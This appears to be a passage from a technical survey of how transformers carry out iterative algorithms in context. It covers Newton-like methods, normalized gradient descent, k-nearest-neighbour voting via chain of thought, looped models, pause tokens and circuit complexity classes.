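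The transformer matched Newton's method after 21 iterations on badly conditioned data, as it had on well-conditioned data, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Half the eigenvalues were 100 and half were 1, with new random directions in every prompt, so the model could not have learned one fixed correction during training.

Fu and colleagues also constructed a transformer that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. It uses a different form of attention from the trained model and performs one iteration per layer instead of three, so it shows that a transformer can run Newton's method but doesn't describe what the trained model learned. BFGS, another fast method, matched the trained model's layers about as well as Newton's method did, so Fu and colleagues claimed only that the model approximates some second-order method.

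Later work found stronger evidence in linear attention models. Von Oswald and colleagues had found an update in trained models and interpreted it as gradient descent on transformed inputs. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that this update can converge at a second-order rate. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues extracted the update from the weights of linear transformers trained to fill in missing blocks of matrices. The extracted rule reproduced the state of every layer with a small error.

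In that rule, each layer rewrites the data as well as the prediction. It replaces the data matrix A with A − cAAᵀA, where c depends on the largest singular value of A. This shrinks large singular values more than small ones, so the condition number κ falls from layer to layer. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of iterations grows only with log κ. But each iteration requires multiplying whole matrices. For a 240-by-240 matrix, the size they used in most of their tests, this takes on the order of 240 times the work of a gradient step.

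The evidence for softmax models has weakened. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with five unknowns and 20 equations. At first, accuracy improved faster with added layers than gradient descent's does with added steps, as Fu and colleagues had found. But the mean squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

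The models also depended on the scale of their training data. Scaling the problems up tenfold increased a 12-layer model's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. With a fixed number of gradient descent steps from zero, the error would grow by a factor of only 100, because the estimate is proportional to the outputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned a standard numerical algorithm. They attribute part of the problem to multiplication, which a single softmax head cannot represent exactly.

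A transformer can thus improve its predictions at a second-order rate over some range without running Newton's method. The evidence for which algorithm the model runs is much stronger for linear attention, because researchers have read the update directly from the weights.

Problems other than least squares may need more layers per step. In a construction from *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024), one Newton step for logistic regression, a classification method, takes at least 11 layers.

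### What a token is worth

All these second-order results are about layers, not generated steps. There appears to be no published chain-of-thought version of Newton's method. Recent theory, such as *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, still uses gradient descent trajectories as training data.

The token format is one obstacle to running a faster method. In Cai and Cao's model, each pass raises the degree of the polynomial in S by at most one, while a Newton step roughly doubles it. The layers in Lutz and colleagues' models avoid this limit by rewriting the data, but a one-layer model with a chain of thought starts every pass from the original examples. To take Newton steps, it would have to write the matrix M_k into the chain. M_k has d² entries and an estimate token holds d, so each step would take about d tokens, at one column per token.

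In ten dimensions with κ = 100, a thousandfold reduction would then take about 90 tokens with Newton's method, compared with 46 for Heavy-Ball and 346 for gradient descent. At κ = 10,000, Newton's method would need 160 tokens and Heavy-Ball 462. The method that takes the fewest steps therefore doesn't always produce the shortest chain.

Chains of the same length can also reduce the error by very different amounts. At κ = 100, 20 tokens of gradient descent leave 67% of the slowest error component, while 20 tokens of Heavy-Ball with the same first step leave about 9%. In ten dimensions, 20 tokens would be enough for only two Newton steps, which leave 92%. Every method needs some minimum number of sequential steps, but the number of tokens alone does not determine how much optimization a model has done.

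## Does the result extend beyond linear regression?

Least squares suits this method unusually well because one linear attention layer can compute its gradient exactly. Other problems have gradients that contain exponentials or take several dependent stages to compute, and some iterative procedures use no gradient at all. Researchers have worked out versions for classification, training a neural network and voting among nearest neighbours. Some of these versions write their intermediate results as generated tokens, while others apply a layer repeatedly.

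### Logistic regression

In a two-class problem, each example has a label y_i of +1 or −1, which is the sign of w*·x_i. Doubling w* changes none of the labels, so the model only has to find its direction. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Chenyang Zhang and Yuan Cao use the exponential loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ exp(−w·z_i), with z_i = y_i x_i.

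The product w·z_i is positive if w classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. Misclassified examples therefore dominate the loss. Its gradient is

∇L(w) = −(1/n) Σ exp(−w·z_i) z_i.

Softmax attention already contains these exponentials. If the current estimate gives each example the score −w·z_i, softmax turns the scores into the weights

p_i = exp(−w·z_i) / Σ_j exp(−w·z_j).

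The denominator equals n times the loss. The weighted sum Σ p_i z_i is therefore exactly −∇L(w)/L(w), and adding η times this sum to the estimate gives

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t)/L(w_t).

This is normalized gradient descent, because the softmax normalization that makes the attention weights sum to one also divides the gradient by the loss. A single softmax head performs the step exactly, which it cannot do for least squares.

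The normalization matters because the exponential loss has no minimum on data that some w classifies perfectly. The loss keeps falling as w gets longer, and the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so plain gradient descent slows down. Dividing by the loss keeps the steps large. Both methods approach the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest example. After T steps, the normalized method's distance from this direction is at most of order (log n)/(ηT). The bound for plain gradient descent is of order (log log T)/(log T), which shrinks much more slowly.

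A case with two examples, z_1 = (1, 0) and z_2 = (0, 2), shows the difference. The maximum-margin direction is (2, 1). Starting from zero with η = 1, the two methods are off by the following angles:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Normalized gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9° | 36.9° |
| 5 | 19.2° | 7.9° |
| 20 | 11.6° | 2.0° |
| 100 | 7.5° | 0.4° |

Both methods take the same first step because the loss at zero is 1. Later, the normalized method adds almost exactly (0.8, 0.4) at every step, while gradient descent's steps keep shrinking.

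Zhang and Cao run these steps through stacked or looped layers, which overwrite the estimate instead of generating a new token. The output has the same format as the input, so a model could also append each estimate as a token and read it back. The model would then have to hide all estimate tokens from attention, as the looped version already does with its single estimate token. A visible estimate token with a score of zero would add exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. Once the loss is small, that 1 would outweigh the examples' terms, and the steps would shrink as they do in plain gradient descent.

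### A layer that differs from its teacher

The training theorem covers a single layer whose target is one step of plain gradient descent from a random starting vector of length 1. The inputs are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the number of examples n is at least of order d², and all the layer's weights start at zero. By symmetry, only two numbers in the weight matrices change during training. One sets the step size and the other rescales the inputs. Zhang and Cao prove that these two numbers converge to values within order 1/d of ηe^{σ²/2} and 1, where η is the step size of the target gradient descent step.

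The trained layer thus performs normalized gradient descent, although its teacher did not. Zhang and Cao take this as a sign that transformers can find algorithms other than the ones they learn from. However, this kind of softmax layer always divides by the sum of its exponentials, so it can't represent the teacher's step exactly. The layer learns a larger step size than the teacher's, but it divides the step by the loss, which in high dimensions is about e^{σ²/2} at a random starting vector. The resulting change is almost the same as the teacher's. The two methods differ noticeably only when the layer is applied repeatedly and the loss falls.

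The theorem's second part covers repeating the trained layer T times on new data, which may come from any centred log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or Laplace distribution. With high probability, the direction of the final estimate differs from that of w* by at most order (log n)/(ηT) plus roughly d/n. More loops reduce the first term, but the second remains because a limited number of examples cannot determine the direction of w* exactly.

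In experiments with 20 and 30 dimensions and 500 examples, the looped model followed normalized gradient descent closely and beat plain gradient descent on three input distributions not used in training. Zhang and Cao also trained looped models from scratch with 5, 10 and 20 loops, using only the true direction as the target. More loops gave a lower loss, and the 20-loop model's weights had the predicted pattern. This suggests that a model can learn the repeated update without intermediate targets, but the theorem does not cover this case.

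The adjustment softmax makes depends on what the model has to output. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study a single layer that outputs the class of a test input rather than a weight vector. They show that softmax attention can perform one gradient step in which examples similar to the test input count more, and the step size falls when many examples are close to it. Their trained models resembled this construction. They study only one step, so their result does not show how the adjustment behaves over a chain of thought.

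### Training a neural network inside the prompt

A harder problem is to train a neural network by gradient descent on examples in the prompt. The transformer's own weights stay fixed. The network being trained exists only as numbers in the transformer's tokens, and the transformer updates those numbers.

One gradient step on such a network takes several operations in sequence. The forward pass through the small network computes each layer's output from the previous layer's output. Comparing the last output with the correct answer gives an error. Backpropagation then carries the error through the layers in reverse order, and each layer's gradient is the product of its error signal and its input.

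Take a network with one unit in each of two layers, so that its output is v_2·ReLU(v_1·x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let both weights be 1, and let the only example be x = 2 with the correct output 3. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step consists of these operations:

| Operation | Values needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, first layer | x = 2, v_1 = 1 | 2 |
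| Forward, second layer | first layer's output 2, v_2 = 1 | 2 |
| Output error | output 2, correct answer 3 | −1 |
| Backward to first layer | error −1, v_2 = 1 | −1 |
| Update v_2 | error −1, first layer's output 2 | 1.2 |
| Update v_1 | error signal −1, x = 2 | 1.2 |

The new output is 1.2·1.2·2 = 2.88, much closer to 3. The first four operations have to run in order, and a deeper network adds one forward and one backward operation per layer.

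*In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds these operations into a stack of transformer layers. To train a network with N layers, the stack uses N attention layers for the forward pass, one for the slopes of the activation functions and one feedforward layer for the output error. Another N layers carry the error back, and two more average the gradient over the examples and update the weights. Each gradient step therefore takes 2N + 4 transformer layers, so training a six-layer network for 100 steps would take 1,600.

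The construction also needs very wide tokens, because each one carries all the network's weights and intermediate results. A six-layer network with 20 inputs and 20 units in every layer has 2,400 weights, not counting biases, compared with 20 for linear regression with the same inputs. The backward pass uses special layers that multiply entries within a token, which standard attention and feedforward layers cannot do exactly. The other operations are also approximate, so every gradient step adds some error, and the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues also prove that a softmax transformer needs only 4 layers per gradient step, but that proof relies on a general approximation theorem and doesn't give an explicit calculation.

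They then trained transformers on examples generated by networks with 3, 4 and 6 layers. The transformers predicted about as accurately as a network trained directly on the examples in the prompt, but did not always match the construction. The experiment shows that transformers can learn these prediction tasks, but not whether they do so by gradient descent.

### One forward or backward operation per step

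A chain of thought can reuse the same transformer layers for all of these operations. In *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent*, a 2026 conference paper, Chen, Ganti and colleagues use the generated sequence as a workspace that grows as needed. They claim in the abstract that a transformer of constant depth can then simulate any number of gradient steps on a network of any size. In another version of the abstract, the transformer has a single layer. Because token width is also fixed, a larger network must take up more tokens, so the chain grows with the size of the network and the number of gradient steps.

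At each generated step, the model computes one forward or backward operation. A mask that changes from step to step restricts the attention heads to the tokens needed for that operation. Chen and colleagues call this dynamic masking. In the two-layer example, the heads would attend only to the output error and v_2 during the step that carries the error back.

They claim that this reduces the total computation by a factor of order N compared with the construction by Wu and colleagues, in which every layer must carry all the information in case a later layer needs it. The factor is plausible because each gradient step takes about 2N operations. The total work grows with N² if each operation handles data for all N layers of the network, but only with N if each handles one layer's data. For a six-layer network, the second approach would take about a sixth of the work.

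Even with the saving, each gradient step takes about 2N sequential operations, so the model generates far more tokens than it takes gradient steps. The theorem is also about what a transformer can represent, and it doesn't show that training would find the weights. Chen and colleagues do report numerical tests that support their theory.

### Voting among nearest neighbours

A chain of thought can also run a procedure that has no loss to minimise. The k-nearest-neighbour method classifies a test input by a majority vote among the k examples closest to it. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) shows that a one-layer softmax transformer can run this method by selecting one neighbour per forward pass.

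Earlier work showed that a single pass is enough for K = 1, because softmax can put almost all its weight on the closest example. Wu and Cao prove that for odd K from 3 up to two less than the number of examples, no fixed choice of weights gives the right answer on every prompt, even if all the distances are clearly different.

The case K = 3 shows why. In a single pass, the prediction is a weighted vote, and each example's relative weight depends on its own position but not on the positions of the others. Suppose A, B and C are the three nearest examples, in that order. If A has the label −1 and the other two have +1, the correct answer is +1, so B and C together must outweigh A. Now move two other examples, D and E, closer to the test input than A, so that the three nearest are D, E and A. If D and E have opposite labels, A decides the vote, so A must outweigh B and C together. But A, B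 and C have not moved, so their relative weights are unchanged, and the two conditions contradict each other.

With a chain of thought, the model can track which examples it has already counted. Each example token contains the input x_i, the label y_i and a position vector p_i. All inputs have length 1, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance. The position vectors are all perpendicular. The latest query token holds the test input, the running total of the votes, and the sum of its own position vector and those of the examples selected so far.

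The layer scores each example as s times its dot product with the test input, and subtracts a penalty c if the query token already contains that example's position vector. With a large s and c of about 2s, softmax puts almost all its weight on the nearest example not yet selected. The residual connection then adds that example's label and position vector to the query token, so the next pass selects the next nearest example.

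The following table divides all scores by s. The labels of A to E are −1, +1, +1, −1 and −1.

| Forward pass | A | B | C | D | E | Selected | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | A | −1 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | B | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | C | +1 |

For K = 3, the model generates two intermediate tokens and then the answer, +1. A penalty of 2s is always large enough because dot products lie between −1 and 1. The score of a selected example falls to −1 or less, below that of every example still available. Query tokens contain their own position vectors, so they receive similar penalties and attention ignores them too.

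Each extra pass here adds another neighbour to the count, whereas an extra step of gradient descent refines the same answer. A fourth pass would bring the total to 0 and a fifth to −1, which are the correct totals for K = 4 and K = 5. The same weights work for every K, so only the number of passes has to change.

### Learning the whole procedure from its first step

Wu and Cao also prove that the model learns this procedure when training supervises only the first step. The target is a query token that contains the label and position vector of the nearest neighbour. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the loss is an average over all possible prompts, and the matrix that copies labels and positions stays fixed. Gradient descent starts with s and c at zero and increases both without limit, while the ratio c/s approaches 2.

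The model learns to penalise selected examples even though none have been selected in the first step, because it learns the penalty from the query token. The query token's dot product with itself is 1, higher than its dot product with any other example can be, so without a penalty it would receive the most attention. Training therefore has to penalise a match between position vectors. These vectors are assigned at random in every prompt, so the model learns the same penalty for all of them, and from the second pass onwards the penalty also applies to the examples already selected.

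This requires less supervision than the teacher trajectories that Huang and colleagues used for regression. The single target is still very informative because it contains the neighbour's position vector as well as its label, and the next step depends on this record. Wu and Cao chose the format of the state, so the model learns how to update it but does not have to discover what to write down.

In experiments, the models started from random weights and trained for 10,000 iterations. With 20 examples in ten dimensions, accuracy on well-separated test problems approached 100% for K = 1, 3 and 5. Models trained to give the answer for K = 3 or K = 5 in one pass did much worse, even though each was trained for its particular K. Training the copying matrix along with the other parameters also led to the predicted weights, so fixing it seems to be a convenience for the proof.

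### Other repeated procedures

Wu and Cao cite two earlier training results for chains of thought that do not perform gradient descent. In one, the model repeatedly applies transition rules to update a state. In the other, it traces a path between two nodes of a tree, one token at a time. In both cases, the next step requires much less information than the whole history of the calculation contains.

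They also cite a result on the power method, which finds the direction in which data vary most. The method multiplies a vector by the covariance matrix, rescales it and repeats. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the second largest, the component in that direction doubles relative to the next one at every step. If the two start equal, it is about a thousand times larger after ten steps. Gradient descent can train a looped linear transformer to do this, with layer normalization rescaling the vector. Each step in that result is a loop rather than a generated token, but the state is a single vector, so it could also fit in a token, as the regression estimate does.

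### Repeating one step or combining different ones

All these procedures need a state that fits in the tokens and an update that the same weights can apply again. The size of the state varies widely. With 20-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, the estimate in linear or logistic regression has 20 entries, and the query token for nearest neighbours has 42. The six-layer network has 2,400 weights plus its intermediate results. A problem with a simple update rule can therefore still need very wide tokens or a very long chain.

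Heavy-Ball also repeats one update, so it doesn't show whether a chain of thought can combine different steps, which Huang and colleagues left open. Combining different steps is closer to ordinary reasoning, where one step might set up an equation, the next solve it and a third check the result. Chen and colleagues' method partly does this, because its forward and backward operations are different calculations. But their order is fixed in advance and the mask selects the inputs for each one, so the model doesn't have to select the next operation or its inputs.

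Yang, Li and Wipf combine steps differently in *An In-Context Learning Theoretic Analysis of Chain-of-Thought*. They study prompts whose examples include intermediate results, and describe an algorithm that learns a complicated function by composing simpler predictors, each found by gradient descent. For instance, if every example shows x, an intermediate value u and the answer y, the model can fit one predictor from x to u and another from u to y. The predictors differ, and the examples show where to divide the problem. None of these theorems covers the harder task of learning that division from final answers alone and choosing the right operation at each point.

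## Is a generated token equivalent to an extra layer or an extra loop?

Many of these iterative procedures run in stacked or looped layers instead of generated tokens. In the regression model of Huang and colleagues, applying the hand-built layer to the whole prompt leaves the examples unchanged and moves the estimate token by one gradient step. Twenty stacked copies of the layer, twenty loops through one copy and twenty generated tokens therefore all produce the same w_20. Xue and colleagues note that they could rewrite their token-generating model as a looped one, because its tokens are vectors of real numbers.

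### Parameters, memory and the number of steps

The three methods have different costs. For 20 gradient steps with d = 10 and n = 20, they compare as follows:

| | Stacked layers | Loops | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 19,360 | 968 | 968 |
| Tokens in the sequence at the last step | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| Attention scores computed | 8,820 | 8,820 | 610 |
| Earlier estimates | Overwritten | Overwritten | Still readable |
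| To take more steps | Add layers | Repeat the loop | Generate more tokens |

The scores for layers and loops are based on every step updating all 21 tokens, as an ordinary transformer layer does. When a model generates tokens, it computes scores only for the newest one and keeps the keys and values of the older tokens in memory, in a KV cache. The drawback is that the sequence grows with every step, though this also keeps older estimates available to methods such as Heavy-Ball.

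Separate layers need more parameters, but each can have its own weights. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, a layer with step size 0.5 removes the whole error in the steep direction, and a second layer with step size 2 removes the rest. Repeating a single layer took 10 steps to come close. The two-layer solution works only if every prompt has the same eigenvalues. A looped model can gain some of this flexibility if it receives the loop number as an extra input, which *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) allows. Position labels give a chain of thought the same kind of information.

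In a model with many layers, a generated token corresponds to an extra loop through all of them, so it can add as many gradient steps as one pass performs.

Loops and tokens also let a model run for more or fewer steps without new weights, but this requires a way to choose when to stop. In the regression models, the researchers set the number of steps. A language model can end its own chain by generating a token that marks the end, whereas a looped model needs a separate stopping rule.

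### Can a looped model learn the steps?

Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear looped transformer can learn multi-step gradient descent, but their guarantee became weaker with every loop. According to Huang and colleagues, it only brings the final loss down to about

d^{5/2} · L · 4^L / √n,

where L is the number of loops. A single gradient step without looping reaches a loss of order d²/n, which is smaller for every L. This was a weakness of the proof, since extra steps of gradient descent reduce the error on well-conditioned data.

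*Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), avoids the problem by setting the weights by hand. In their task, the model receives examples and a number α and has to produce a vector whose product with the hidden weight vector is close to α. After T loops, the error is at most

|α| · exp(−T/(2κ)).

The bound has no term that grows with the number of loops, and a number of examples proportional to d is enough to keep κ small. Its estimate of speed is conservative. At κ = 100, it guarantees a thousandfold reduction after 1,382 loops, about four times as many as gradient descent needs with the best fixed step size. The construction requires no learning, so whether training would find these weights remains an open question.

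Theorem 4.3 by Huang and colleagues, the result on looped training described earlier, closes part of that gap. It shows that the loss can fall to about

(L² d log² d / n)^L.

If n is large enough to make the bracket smaller than 1, raising the bracket to the power L makes the bound much smaller. With five loops in ten dimensions, the older bound falls below 1 only with about 2.6 trillion examples. The newer one is about 0.00001 with 13,000 examples, if all the unstated constants are 1.

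The improvement comes from a better estimate of the high powers of S in the gradient. Gatmiry and colleagues bounded these powers by counting terms, and their bound grows exponentially with L. Huang and colleagues used the fact that S is very likely to be close to the identity when n is large, so the powers of I − SA stay close to those of I − A, where A is the matrix that training adjusts.

### Problems that need fewer loops than tokens

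Outside regression, a loop can do more than a token. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can simulate a deterministic chain of thought with one loop per token. The transformer masks its updates so that each loop fills in only the next position. Without the mask, each loop could update many positions at once.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) describes a calculation as a graph in which each node is a small operation and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. It proves that a chain of thought can evaluate the graph with a number of tokens proportional to the number of nodes. A looped model can do it with a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth, the length of its longest path. If a model has to combine 64 items in pairs into one result, the graph has 63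 operations but only 6 levels.

Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The first is to compose a sequence of group elements, much like working out the combined effect of 64 shuffles. The others are deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, evaluating an arithmetic expression and computing the edit distance between two strings. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
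|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group composition | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped model solved the composition task at exactly six loops, matching the task's six levels. On connectivity and edit distance, the chain-of-thought model was eventually more accurate, but it needed up to 64 tokens. Training also differed, since the chain-of-thought models learned from the written steps of a sequential algorithm, while the looped models used a curriculum on some tasks.

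Each loop recomputes the whole sequence, while each chain-of-thought step computes one new token, so equal numbers of steps can involve different amounts of computation. Xu and Sato argue that the two kinds of step nevertheless take a similar amount of time, because a computer generating tokens spends much of its time fetching stored keys and values, which leaves its processors partly idle.

The looped model saves steps by evaluating a whole level at once, but it must then store all of that level's results. In Xu and Sato's theorem, the number of parameters grows with the size of the graph. Because looping doesn't lengthen the sequence, *To CoT or To Loop?* instead assumes that the intermediate results fit into memory proportional to the input length. A chain of thought doesn't need this assumption, since every step adds a new position.

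Gradient descent can't use this kind of parallelism across steps, because each iterate depends on the one before. Within a step, the calculations for the n examples and d coordinates can run in parallel, and Huang and colleagues' tokens allow this because each one holds a complete estimate. If each token could hold only one coordinate, a looped model would need about d times fewer steps than one generating tokens.

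### Loops inside each generated token

A model can also combine the two methods by looping several times before it generates each token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs such a model for any calculation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. With L loops per token, the model generates 1/L as many tokens as the same construction without loops and needs a context window 1/L as long. The number of sequential operations stays the same, so generating 1,000 tokens with eight loops each performs the same calculation as generating 8,000 tokens without loops.

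Zhou and Lu's looped model has difficulty retrieving earlier results. In a transformer without loops, every layer can read something from every past token. In the looped model, the third loop at one position can read only what entered the third loop at earlier positions, so each result must be in the right loop's memory when the model needs it.

The construction stores the machine's data in queues, and the model reads the oldest symbol at each step. With four loops per token and a queue of nine symbols, each step reads the symbol from eight steps earlier. Eight steps are exactly two tokens, so that symbol is in the same loop's memory, two positions back. The construction works if every queue is one symbol longer than a multiple of L, the number of loops per token.

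Zhou and Lu prove only that such a model exists. They assume that its memory already contains the correct entries for every loop when generation begins, and they do not count the computation needed to produce them. They also suspect that the model would be hard to train with many loops. The text would contain only every L-th state, so ordinary next-token training would provide no targets for the states in between. Training text that showed only the gradient descent iterates w_8, w_16 and w_24 would leave the same gaps.

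### How much a token can carry

In a language model, each forward pass can use more than the token chosen by the previous one. The KV cache also stores vectors from every layer, so layer 20 at a new position can read what layer 19 produced at earlier positions. But information can only move upwards this way, so an estimate that has gone through all the layers can re-enter the first layer only through the chosen token.

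A generated token carries much less information than a hidden vector can hold. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, although a model can't use all of them reliably.

An estimate with ten coordinates at 16 bits each contains 160 bits, so it takes at least ten tokens. With κ = 100, the 346 steps that gradient descent needs for a thousandfold reduction would then take about 3,460 tokens. Ordinary text would take more, because a written number is often split over several tokens and most of the vocabulary is words. Some of the extra passes could still be useful, because a model that writes one coordinate at a time could use the coordinates it has just written to calculate the next one, as coordinate descent does.

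### Rounding the estimate

Using fewer bits shortens the chain but limits its accuracy. Suppose each step multiplies the error by ρ, and rounding then adds at most δ. In the worst case, the error follows

e_{t+1} = ρe_t + δ,

which settles at δ/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.05:

| Steps | Error without rounding | Error with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.361 |
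| 10 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |

Rounding causes little of the error at first, but after about 20 steps it accounts for most of it, and further steps barely help. The earlier example in which an estimate stalled at 0.8 instead of reaching 1 fits this formula. Rounding to one decimal place adds an error of at most 0.05 at each step, so with ρ = 0.8 the total error can settle at anything up to 0.25.

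Badly conditioned data makes the effect worse. With ρ = 0.98 and the same δ, the error settles at 0.5, ten times higher than at ρ = 0.8. For numbers between −1 and 1, lowering this limit to 0.001 takes about 12.3 bits per coordinate at ρ = 0.8 and 15.6 bits at ρ = 0.98. A large condition number therefore requires both more steps and more bits per estimate.

### Why a wrong token is different from rounding

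Rounding chooses the nearest available value, so its error never exceeds δ. But a language model assigns a probability to every token, and the software may sample one that represents a very different number. If the model writes 4.88 instead of 0.488, the estimate moves by more than 4, no matter how many digits the format allows. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but that token can also be wrong.

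Such mistakes become likely in long chains. If each token is correct with probability 99.9%, a chain of 3,460 tokens has a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong token.

The damage from a mistaken token depends on the procedure. Gradient descent computes each step from the original examples, so it can recover if the update is stable. In a direction where ρ = 0.8 and the answer is 1, an estimate of 4.88 would come within 0.01 of the answer after 27 more steps. A mistake in the last token would remain, because no step follows it. In the nearest-neighbour procedure, an error in the running total carries into every later total, because no later step corrects it.

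Random tokens are useful for some problems, though. A model can estimate how many solutions a problem has by sampling many attempts, which a looped model cannot do if it is deterministic until it gives its answer. Xu and Sato tested how evenly their models sampled from all the valid colourings of a graph. The chain of thought came closer to an even spread, while the looped model kept producing a smaller set of colourings.

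### Feeding back a hidden vector

A single token can carry only limited information from one forward pass to the next. Coconut (chain of continuous thought), a method Hao and colleagues developed in 2024, avoids this limit by using the last hidden vector from a forward pass directly as the input at the next position, instead of choosing a token. The original version can switch between these vectors and ordinary words.

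A continuous chain of thought returns the complete vector to the first layer, as a loop does, limited only by numerical precision. It also gives the vector a new position in the sequence, as an ordinary chain of thought does for each token. Xu and Sato prove that continuous chains, like loops, can evaluate a whole level of a graph in one step, because a wide enough vector can hold many intermediate results. They also cite work showing that a continuous chain can explore several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

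Huang and colleagues' model uses real-valued tokens, which makes it much closer to this method than to written reasoning. A ten-dimensional estimate takes up one position instead of ten, and sampling can't introduce mistakes. Theorems about how many steps the model needs apply to text only if we also account for how it writes each estimate and how often it writes the wrong token.

A language model with continuous thoughts differs in having no slot reserved for an estimate, so it would have to develop its own format. It also has no teacher trajectory, because people don't write down worked solutions as hidden vectors. Xu and Sato found looped transformers easier to train than Coconut, so they used only looped models in their experiments. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how well continuous chains work in practice.

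### Filler and pause tokens

Some researchers have added tokens with no content, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. These filler or pause tokens give the model more positions to compute in, but they do not add sequential steps.

Filler dots don't lengthen the longest path from question to answer, because their content is known in advance and the model can process them all in parallel with the question. In each layer, a dot can read what earlier layers computed at other positions, but not what the same layer is computing there. In a four-layer model, the longest path therefore goes through four layers, whether there are 10 dots or 1,000. If the model instead generates ten tokens whose content depends on the calculation, its output can return to the first layer ten times. The longest path then takes 11 passes through the four layers, or 44 layers in total.

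For the same reason, a one-layer regression model with 20 dots can still perform only one gradient step. The dots add constants to the attention sum but no new estimate. This is true even if the model generates the dots one by one, because their content still doesn't depend on what it has calculated.

*Think before you speak* (2023), in which Goyal and colleagues train language models with pause tokens, draws the same distinction. Adding layers or generating reasoning steps makes the calculation longer, while pause tokens add almost no time if enough processors are available. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the effect of pause tokens as wider parallel computation. The extra width lets a transformer solve more problems, but the paper notes that pause tokens are still strictly less powerful than a chain of thought.

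### What dots can do

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested filler tokens on problems chosen to benefit from parallel work. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. In the main task, 3SUM, each input is a short list of digits, and the model must decide whether any three inputs have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. The inputs 10, 73 and 27 qualify because both columns add up to 10.

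With 12 inputs there are 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so a model can use one dot for each pair. In one layer, the model adds the pair's two inputs at that dot, and in the next, it searches for a third input that brings the sum to zero. At the answer token, it then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot. With more inputs, the model needs more dots but the same number of layers.

The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but models without them had low accuracy even after five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the number of inputs grew to 12.

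In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but a random offset shifted every digit, and only the last token of the question specified the offset. The model therefore processed the inputs before the offset was available. Repeating the inputs as filler gave the model new positions where it could remove the offset, and accuracy reached 94%. Without filler, the model again failed to solve the task.

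The models learned to use the dots from training data that mixed filler examples with written chains of thought, not from final answers alone. For 3SUM, these chains listed the sums of all pairs, which the model can calculate independently of one another. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains that adapted to each problem, so that later steps depended on earlier results, but training on these did not teach the model to use filler effectively. Each iterate of gradient descent also depends on the one before it, so dots could not replace the estimates in its chain.

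## What does this show about the limits on serial computation?

Gradient descent has to take its steps in order, but another method might solve the same problem with far fewer dependent steps. Complexity theorists study how many such steps a problem needs regardless of the method, and their results apply to transformers much more general than the regression models.

### What one forward pass can compute

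These results compare a transformer with a circuit, which is a network of simple gates without loops. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor for every gate, the depth determines how long the calculation takes. Theorists sort problems into classes by how fast size and depth have to grow with the input length n:

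| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | The same, but with majority gates too, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 |
| NC | Solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n |
| P | Solvable by an ordinary step-by-step algorithm in a polynomial number of steps |
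| P/poly | Solvable by circuits of polynomial size and any depth, with an unrelated circuit for each input length if necessary |

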